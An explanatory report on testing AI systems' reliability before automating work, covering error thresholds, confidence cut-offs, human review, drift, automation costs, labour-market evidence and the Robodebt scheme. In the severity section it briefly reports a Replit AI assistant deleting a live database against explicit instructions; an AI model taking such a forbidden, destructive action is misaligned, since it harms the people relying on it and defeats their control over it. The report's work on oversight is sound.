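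They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would need no separate measure of reliability, because a model that was always right would always be consistent. They accept this at 100% accuracy but argue that models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder tests. Below that level, two equally accurate models can differ in how predictable their failures are.

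### Elementary questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers released in late 2026, is a newer test of that objection. It consists of 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly in each of four runs, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

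| Model | One run | Same question, four runs | Four versions, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

All 18 models could solve at least one version in nearly every group, so their low scores on the strictest measure mostly reflect errors on kinds of problems they can solve. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right on only some runs.

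The objection is partly right for these short questions, because the more accurate models were generally more reliable too. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra had the same accuracy on single runs, and their scores on the strictest test, 85.8% and 83.4%, did not differ significantly. But even GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, failed that test on about one group in 13.

Small changes in a question could greatly change the number of wrong answers. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Models answered that version incorrectly in 78 of 108 runs, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined. A test that included only one of the easier versions would not have revealed the problem, which is why the fourth step of the procedure is worth doing.

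About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Letting the model reason for longer helped much more with text than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strictest score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. A firm whose documents include charts or photographs should therefore test those documents separately.

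These scores are probably worse than a firm would see on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Most of the models they later tested were newer, however. A single Google model graded all the answers. Individual participants answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, even though the researchers had kept only those that at least three of four people solved. The researchers did not ask participants to answer 16 times in a row, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

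### Task length and success rate

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

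GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and, according to the forum user tdko, an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 and a half hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, though in March METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements.

Even 80% is far too low for most unattended work, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length that passes through GPT-5's two figures reaches 99% at about half a minute. This is only an extrapolation into a region where METR has little data, and newer models would do much better.

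METR's test tasks are becoming too easy for measuring the newest models reliably. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's tasks are also better defined than ordinary work. They are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions and can be scored by a program. The human times come from people who don't know the project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. The figures are useful for following progress, but the shop can't use them to judge whether its software handles refund emails well enough.

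### Severity, thresholds and sample size

The shop needs to grade its errors by severity before comparing them with a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues assign a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 to each breach of a rule and calculate:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of the breaches)

An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98. So does one that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks but always in the most serious way, although most firms would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. On τ-bench, the most common breach was an incorrect charge or refund, which is the kind of error the shop has to worry about.

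The shop should therefore set a separate threshold for each level of severity. It should set them before seeing the results, because a manager who has already paid for the software may decide that 4% is acceptable after all. Testing the clerks on the same 300 emails would give a fair standard. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring AI agents to meet a minimum score before going live, an idea that comes from industries such as aviation.

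The number of cases limits what a test can establish. Suppose the software makes no errors in 300 cases. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%, so the shop can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases without an error | True error rate probably below |
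|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of the ones the software will handle, and that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. Running 60 emails five times each doesn't count as 300 cases, because the runs repeat the same emails. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below its 2% threshold, the shop can allow only one error in 300 emails, counting one run per email, even though 2% of 300 is six.

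No practical test can show that a catastrophic error is rare enough. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and engineers can't establish that through test flights alone. The shop gets more protection from a fixed rule in its payment program, allowing refunds only to the card used for the purchase, than from any number of trial emails.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

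A system that misses the threshold on all emails together may still meet it on those it answers with high confidence. Many systems can give a confidence score with each answer, and the firm can send every email that scores below a cut-off to a clerk. Suppose the shop's software gets 50 of 1,000 test emails wrong, mostly ones with low scores. A suitable cut-off would send most of those 50 to the clerk.

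| Cut-off | Emails settled by software | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 900 | 18 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 800 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

Each time the cut-off rises, clerks have to read more emails to prevent one error. Raising it from 80% to 90% sends them 100 more emails and prevents nine errors, or one for every 11 emails. Raising it to 95% sends another 200 and prevents six more errors, or one for every 33. The second increase makes sense only if a wrong refund is much more expensive than reading an email. Clerks will also get some of these emails wrong, so the real gain is smaller.

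The shop should choose the cut-off on one sample and confirm it on another, because the value that performs best on the first sample may do so partly by chance. Even then, three errors in 600 emails are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.3%.

A cut-off works only if the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Calibration is a different property: answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A system that is right on 95% of emails and reports 95% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can pick out its errors.

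The difference matters because calibration and discrimination haven't improved together. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A firm therefore has to test the cut-off on its own task rather than rely on a supplier's statement that a model is well calibrated.

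Hedging in a system's answers can't replace a measurement of its reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether hedging is a useful warning.

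The shop could also run each email through the system twice and send it to a clerk if the two answers differ. This would catch many of the errors that the system makes only some of the time, but it could miss those that it repeats every time.

### People who miss errors

In the month when software and clerks work side by side, the clerks should decide each case before they see the software's answer. People who see an answer first tend to favour it, which psychologists call automation bias.

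*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2019, in which participants read case files about defendants awaiting trial. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people anchored on the number. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the problem, since the same book reports a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

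In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the easy parts of the work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge cited evidence that even motivated people can't keep it up for more than about half an hour. The operator also has to step in at the hardest moments, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, because failures are rarer and the operator gets less practice handling them.

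Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents are repeating this pattern. Companies tell users to check an agent's work but provide hardly any tools for doing so, and long use of automation weakens the judgement that checking requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure how quickly people lose the ability to supervise current agents.

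Human review can still be valuable, as it was for machine translations and in the Swedish breast-screening trial. In both cases, people had to do a good part of the task themselves. Clicking "Approve" on 300 refunds in an afternoon doesn't require that, so the results may be much closer to Bainbridge's prediction.

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. The shop could add 50 decisions it knows are wrong to the clerks' queue and block them from taking effect. If the clerks catch 35, their detection rate is 70%. At that rate, if the software makes 20 real errors in 1,000 emails, about six will get through. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the best planted errors are mistakes the software made during testing.

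### Drift

A system that passes its test may become less accurate later, even if nobody changes it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends making evaluation part of regular maintenance because the world keeps changing after a system is put into use. Rabanser and colleagues also advise repeating tests periodically because an agent can become less reliable without any visible sign.

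Where a change shows up depends on its cause. If the shop starts selling abroad and receives emails in Portuguese, the inputs have drifted. The software will probably become less confident and send more cases to clerks. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days and nobody updates the instructions, the rules have drifted. The software will keep refusing requests on day 45 with full confidence, so the exception rate won't change. Only an audit against the current policy or a customer complaint will reveal the error.

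A third possibility is that the supplier has replaced or changed the model. Rerunning the original 300 emails is a good way to detect this, because any difference in the results must come from the system. But the old emails can't show whether customers have begun to ask for different things, so the shop also needs a fresh sample from time to time.

The monthly audit needs a threshold for investigating, such as four or more errors in a random sample of 100 cases. If the software normally gets 1% of its settled cases wrong, clerks will find that many errors in only about 2% of months, so there will be few false alarms. If the error rate rises to 5%, they will find that many in about 74% of months, so the audit will usually catch the rise within two months. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the clerks spot every error in the sample. The sample must also come from the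 cases the software settled by itself, because clerks already see the exceptions and auditing only those would miss every error in the settled cases.

### How much oversight to keep

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three common roles for the person in charge. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system and steps in when something unusual happens. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. One firm can use all three for the same task. The shop's clerks might approve every refund above $100 and handle the uncertain cases below that amount, while a manager reads the monthly audit.

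Test results alone can't determine the right position, because two systems with the same error rate may do very different amounts of damage. Under the protocol in *When Not to Automate* (2026), a firm records, among other things, how often exceptions occur, how serious an error would be, what reversing a decision would cost, whether people could still do the work by hand, and how long the firm could manage without the system. A $20 refund costs little to reverse or write off, so an occasional audit may be enough. Wrongly closing a customer's account is harder to put right, so the shop may want a person to approve each closure even if the software has never made a mistake.

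Whoever supervises the system must also be able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a combination of monitoring and intervention. A manager who sees the error rate climbing on a Friday evening but can't stop automatic payments until the supplier answers the phone on Monday can monitor the system but not intervene in time. Before going live, the shop should test the off switch and check that unsettled emails go to a clerk once the system is off.

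The clerks also need enough practice to take over if the software fails. The shop could have them handle 50 ordinary emails a month without seeing the software's decisions, and their answers could go into the next test sample.

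## Does automating the task pay, and who gains?

A refund system that passes its reliability test may still cost more than the clerks it replaces. The test results also help to estimate that cost, which depends heavily on how many items people have to review and how many mistakes get past them.

### The cost of one item

For a single task, the cost of an automated item has four parts:

cost per item = (set-up cost / number of items) + running cost + (share reviewed × cost of a review) + (share with undetected errors × loss per error)

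Suppose a clerk's time costs $3 an item and the clerk gets 1% of items wrong, at an average loss of $80 per error. Errors then add $0.80, so each item costs $3.80. A system costs $0.05 an item to run. People review 15% of its items at $3 each, which adds $0.45. Undetected errors in 0.5% of all items, also at $80 each, add $0.40. Each item now costs $0.90, which saves the firm $2.90. If the system costs $60,000 to set up, it breaks even after 60,000 / 2.90 ≈ 20,700 items. A shop with 1,000 refund emails a month would break even in about 21 months.

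| Change to the example | Cost per item, without set-up | Items to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.90 | 20,700 |
| Running the system is free | $0.85 | 20,300 |
| People review every item, and undetected errors fall to 0.2% | $3.21 | 101,700 |
| Undetected errors rise to 4% | $3.70 | 600,000 |
| Undetected errors rise to 5% | $4.50 | Never |

At a 4% error rate, the shop would need 50 years of emails to recover its $60,000. A cheaper model would make almost no difference because running costs are already the smallest part of the total. A model that is more accurate, or better at flagging its own mistakes, would help much more.

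Maintenance also matters at low volumes. If the shop spends $15,000 a year on keeping the rules and connections up to date, that adds $1.25 to the cost of each of its 12,000 yearly emails, and breaking even takes about three years instead of 21 months.

The calculation is also very sensitive to rare, large losses. If one item in 100,000 leads to a $500,000 loss, that adds an average of $5 to the cost of each item and makes the system more expensive than the clerk. Testing can't rule out an error that rare, so a firm should cap the possible loss before it trusts the calculation.

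### Which vision tasks were worth automating

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison across a large part of the US economy, for 414 business tasks that computer vision, software that interprets images, might be able to do. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker had to be, then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years. They counted a task as worth automating if the system cost less than the workers' time.

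Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A system that did this perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. They put the engineering cost of a typical system at $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. At their 5% discount rate, and counting only wages, about 45 such bakeries would have to share one system to cover the engineering.

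Firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for vision work. That share would rise to 30% if a system were worth twice as much as the worker it replaced. Even with free data, free computing and a very small engineering team, it would reach only 49%, because so much of the work is spread thinly across small firms.

In the study, each firm pays to adapt a model to its own task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls this adaptation "the last mile" and reports that automating 80% of the vision tasks was technically feasible. The 23% figure therefore mostly reflects cost.

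*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by several of the same researchers, models firms that choose how accurate a system to build and leave the remaining work to people. Costs rise steeply with accuracy, so a firm may do best with a moderately accurate system. If every firm builds its own, automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for 10.8% of the pay for vision work, and full automation for only 2.4%. The study uses a new cost model, so the drop from the earlier 23% doesn't mean automation has become less attractive.

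If all the firms in an industry group use one system, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy does, it reaches 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, but this fits their results for single firms much better than their results for shared systems. A buyer of ready-made software is closer to the shared case because the supplier has already spread the development cost over many customers. Li and colleagues treat sharing across the economy as an upper limit, and every bakery using a shared model would still need a camera and someone to install it.

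The number of possible answers also affects the cost. An airport security screener sorts what appears on a screen into a few categories, and in the model it is worthwhile to automate nearly all of this visual work, about 24% of the screener's time. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying animals, but they have more than 250 categories to tell apart, so automation is worthwhile for less than half of that time.

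When people still do part of the work, most of the benefit comes from sending them only the uncertain cases, according to research by Nikhil Agarwal and others that Li and colleagues cite. Also showing them the machine's prediction added little, because they gave it too little weight and put in less effort when the prediction looked certain.

### When checking costs more than doing

In the worked example, reviews and undetected errors account for $0.85 of the system's $0.90. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. They expect the cost of automating tasks to keep falling much faster than the cost of verifying the results. In simplified form, their two equations are:

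cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Knowledge here includes both public information and a firm's own data. If computing power and knowledge both double, the cost to automate falls by three-quarters. The cost to verify doesn't change, because the expert's day is no longer and the outcome takes just as long to appear. A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when doing so costs less than a budget set by the value of the task. Office tasks then fall into four zones:

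| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching payments with invoices | Runaway risk zone: writing a five-year strategy |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a jammed printer | Pure tacit zone: calming a feud between two departments |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm can produce work cheaply but can't afford to check its quality. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that firms will use AI there anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. They also expect fewer people to be able to check work well. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their tasks removes that training. Experts who correct an AI system's output also produce the data that later systems learn from.

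The theory explains why early AI products did well at tasks whose results people could check in seconds, such as short pieces of code. But its two equations are assumed rather than estimated from data, and some of the assumptions are open to serious objections.

One problem is how the model defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as with an automatic software test, it counts as execution instead. Only checks that nobody has yet automated still count as verification, so verification remains scarce partly by definition. Progress in automatic checking may make work much safer without lowering the cost of verification in the model.

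Sampling further weakens the argument, because the number of cases needed to estimate an error rate depends very little on the total. A shop that audits 100 random refunds a month pays the same for the audit whether its software settles 1,000 refunds or 100,000, so human checking doesn't have to grow in step with the machine's output. Sampling works well for frequent, modest errors but not for rare, disastrous ones.

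The model also assumes that unverified work contributes nothing useful and uses up resources, which is too harsh. By the cost formula, an unchecked item costs only its error rate times the loss from an error, which for a searchable transcript is close to zero. Some human work can't be verified immediately either, such as a strategist's five-year plan. The useful comparison is therefore between unverified machine work and unverified human work, and in some tasks the machine may be the better choice. Caution is more justified where one system makes the same mistake at thousands of firms, which individual strategists are much less likely to do.

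### What agents could do and what firms use

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) tried to measure how much of the world's work people could hand to the AI agents available in October 2026. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate all 18,796 task descriptions in the O*NET database on a four-level scale.

| Level | What it means | Share of task descriptions |
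|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI has no meaningful role | 25.9% |
| 1 | A person does the task, with AI helping at each step | 24.1% |
| 2 | An agent does substantial steps alone, but a person must do an essential step or correct the work | 47.6% |
| 3 | An agent finishes the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

Across 146 countries, weighted by employment, tasks at level 2 or 3 take up 35.2% of working time, and tasks at level 3 alone take up 2.5%. The share for both levels together is 48.7% in rich countries and 22.5% in the poorest, where more people do physical work. Clerical jobs have the most tasks at level 3. The models also recorded the barriers to automating each task. In office work, the most common was the need for access to systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach, which often depends on how a firm has set up its software.

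These numbers depend a good deal on which model does the rating and what instructions it gets. When the two models' ratings differed, the index used the lower level. Haiku's ratings alone would have given 51.4% instead of 35.2%. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% at level 2 or above under neutral instructions, but 56.8% of the same tasks when its instructions described it as a coding agent with tools.

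People also rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings broadly matched the models' on which tasks agents could help with, but not on which ones agents could finish. Of the 50 tasks people rated at level 3, the models rated 42 at level 2, mostly on the grounds that a person still had to check the result. The figure of 2.5% is therefore much less reliable than the general ranking of jobs. One of the researchers led the human rating, so it was not fully independent.

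The index also leaves out cost. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires technology to do a meaningful part of a task with enough quality and reliability, and at a low enough effective cost.

Actual use is harder to summarise because each source measures something different. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared their index with the use of Anthropic's Claude and found a correlation of 0.86 across 101 countries and 0.69 across occupations. People therefore tend to use AI where, according to the index, agents could work. But Anthropic also made the models that produced the ratings, which may have raised both correlations.

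Data from AI companies show that businesses delegate more than individuals do. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, where the user hands over a task instead of working on it with the model. In ordinary conversations with Claude, the share was about half. OpenAI's researchers found that by mid-2025 about 73% of messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts were unrelated to work. These records can't show whether anyone used the result or how long a person spent checking it.

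Official surveys include firms that use no AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms said around the start of 2026 that they had recently used AI in some part of their business. A few months earlier, when the question covered only the production of goods and services, the figure was about half that. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share, about 70%, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, but its sample and questions differed from those of the official surveys. All these surveys count a firm as a user whether it has automated its whole accounts department or one manager sometimes drafts emails with a chatbot.

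These usage figures are older than the October 2026 index, so the gap between what agents could do and what firms use them for may already have narrowed. The cost formula would still predict some gap, because a task at level 2 still needs a person and a small firm may not have enough of the work to recover the set-up cost.

### Why the job may remain

The firm saves the $3 of clerk's time in the worked example only if it pays for fewer hours or gives the clerk other useful work. If software takes over one of a clerk's 20 tasks, the firm still needs someone for the other 19.

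The tasks left to the worker may become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a job whose overall quality is the product of the quality of each task, so one task done badly can ruin the whole job. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest.

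Suppose an office manager spends two hours a day on each of four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over one task at the same quality. The manager now has 2.67 hours for each of the other three and, if quality rises in proportion to time, does each at a quality of 1.33. Output rises to 1 × 1.33³ ≈ 2.37, whereas adding up the time saved would suggest a gain of only one-third. If the software's quality were only 0.5, output would still rise, to about 1.19.

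This is why Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices based on the average share of tasks AI can do will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. But the size of the effect comes from assuming that a third more time makes the work a third better, which might be roughly true of preparing for a difficult negotiation but isn't true of filing a form, which a clerk either files correctly or doesn't.

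The same model is much less comforting for jobs with few tasks. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas points out that a firm that automates the last task in a job can save the entire salary, so it has a reason to spend far more on automating that task than on automating one of 20. The essay's main example is long-haul trucking, where driving is most of the job. An office worker who only enters data is in a similar position. A reader commented under the essay that a job with many tasks could become steadily more valuable, then disappear suddenly once only one or two tasks remain.

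Employment also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a firm employs 100 people to provide a service, automation doubles what each can produce, and the price halves. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%, sales grow to 2.83 times their old level and the firm needs 141 people. If a 1% cut raises sales by only 0.5%, sales grow to 1.41 times their old level and the firm needs 71. Many clerical tasks are probably closer to the second case, because a firm doesn't receive more invoices just because it can process them cheaply.

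A firm may also regroup the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive, and that AI does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. For example, if AI can do three consecutive steps of a six-step process, a person may need to check only the result of the last one, whereas alternating AI and human steps would create three handovers to check. It can therefore make sense to let AI do a step that a person does slightly better, to keep the chain unbroken. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the gains arrive only after AI becomes good enough to make longer chains worthwhile, so a firm could see little benefit from several model upgrades and a large one from the next.

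### Employment and entry-level hiring

Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that AI has had small effects on overall employment but a possibly serious one on people starting their careers. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and early agents, so it may understate the effects of current systems.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to track employment. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones. Catalini, Hui and Wu note that the decline was concentrated where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or grew where AI mainly assisted people.

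The timing makes this hard to interpret. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and both would have hurt young programmers. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally, but not those that affect junior programmers more than junior salespeople.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern with different data in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. American firms that adopted generative AI went on to employ fewer junior workers than firms that didn't, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to hire fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt it.

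Broader studies have found very little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Firms expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

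Part of the explanation may be that losses and gains cancel out inside firms. Li and colleagues cite work by Hampole and others finding that productivity gains and moving staff to other tasks largely offset the loss of tasks to AI. Firms whose AI exposure was concentrated in a few tasks could even need more labour.

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But they found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation, though this result was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but it isn't clear which findings would benefit it.

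These results can all be true together. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their hiring barely changes the average. Firms can also stop hiring much more easily than they can dismiss people. If hiring has slowed because of AI, unemployment among experienced workers would be among the last figures to change.

### Who receives the savings

In the worked example, automation saves $2.90 an item, but the firm may not keep all of it. A supplier that knows what a clerk costs could charge $1 an item for software that costs five cents to run. The firm's saving would then fall to $1.95 an item, and it would need to process about 30,800 items to break even. Competition between suppliers pushes the price down, and the firm's own rivals push it to pass some of the saving on to customers.

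Workers have received little of the gain so far. The Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that they received only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains as higher pay. When a clerk on a fixed salary finishes early, the employer usually gets the benefit, or the clerk gets some free time if the employer doesn't notice.

Which workers gain may change as the technology improves. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model people who either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of their cases, better machines first narrow the differences in what workers produce and then widen them. For example, a mediocre writing assistant mostly helps bad writers. Once it writes better than everyone, the remaining differences come from other skills, which may be very unequal. Catalini,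 Hui and Wu expect the largest rewards to go to people and firms that can verify AI's work and accept liability for it.

Wages do worse in theories of the very long run. In the model economy of *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), using data to automate tasks eventually produces explosive growth while wages stagnate, so the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. This result is not a forecast, but it shows that rapid growth would not necessarily raise pay.

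Estimates of the total gain are just as uncertain, partly because of the vision study. Daron Acemoglu estimated in a widely cited 2025 paper that AI will raise American productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that only 23% of the tasks exposed to AI will be worth automating, a figure he took from the vision study by Svanberg and colleagues. Replacing it with the 96.7% that Li and colleagues calculate for systems shared within an industry would raise the estimate to about 2.8%. Neither the 23% nor the 96.7% comes from language tasks, which make up much of the work that firms now give to AI.

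## Should a task be automated because it can be?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government automated the calculation it used to decide whether people had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was unlawful and did a great deal of harm, even though the steps were easy to write down, the inputs were digital, and two clerks working by hand would have reached the same answer as the software.

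### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their income every two weeks. Employers give the tax office only a total and a period of employment, which can be as broad as the whole financial year. A royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated how the scheme combined the two records. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

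The software compared the employer's total with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then billed the person for any benefit they would not have qualified for on that averaged income.

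Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, $26,000 in total, then loses the job and lives on benefit from January to June. The employer reports the whole financial year as the period of employment. Averaging assigns $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when the person earned nothing. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100.

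| January to June, per fortnight | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The person reported truthfully every fortnight and owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the supposed debt comes to $5,850, which the scheme's 10% penalty would raise to $6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but it was least accurate for the kind of people the department applied it to. The commission's expert wrote in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' earnings are especially uneven across a tax year because it doesn't coincide with the academic year.

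Robodebt passes all the technical tests if its task is defined as "divide the total and compare", but it fails if the task is "find out what this person owes", because the tax record doesn't contain fortnightly income. The department had replaced a hard task with an easy one, much as a firm does when it replaces "a reasonable hotel" with a price limit. But a firm may change its own expense policy, while the department had no power to change the Social Security Act. Its sister department's lawyers had pointed out in 2014 that the Act required actual fortnightly income. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

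A reliability test might not have exposed the problem either. Testers who used the averaging rule to prepare their answer key would have marked nearly all of the software's results correct, except where bugs counted the same earnings twice. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reached a similar conclusion, that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available to it.

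Automation made the bad rule far more damaging. Compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by reading the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a *week*, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 averaging had decided the cases of 99,404 people, or 76% of the cases that went through the online system.

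According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some recipients went without food. Mothers told the Robodebt Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The government stopped using averaging in November 2019 and later promised refunds. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The original budget package, most of which was Robodebt, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

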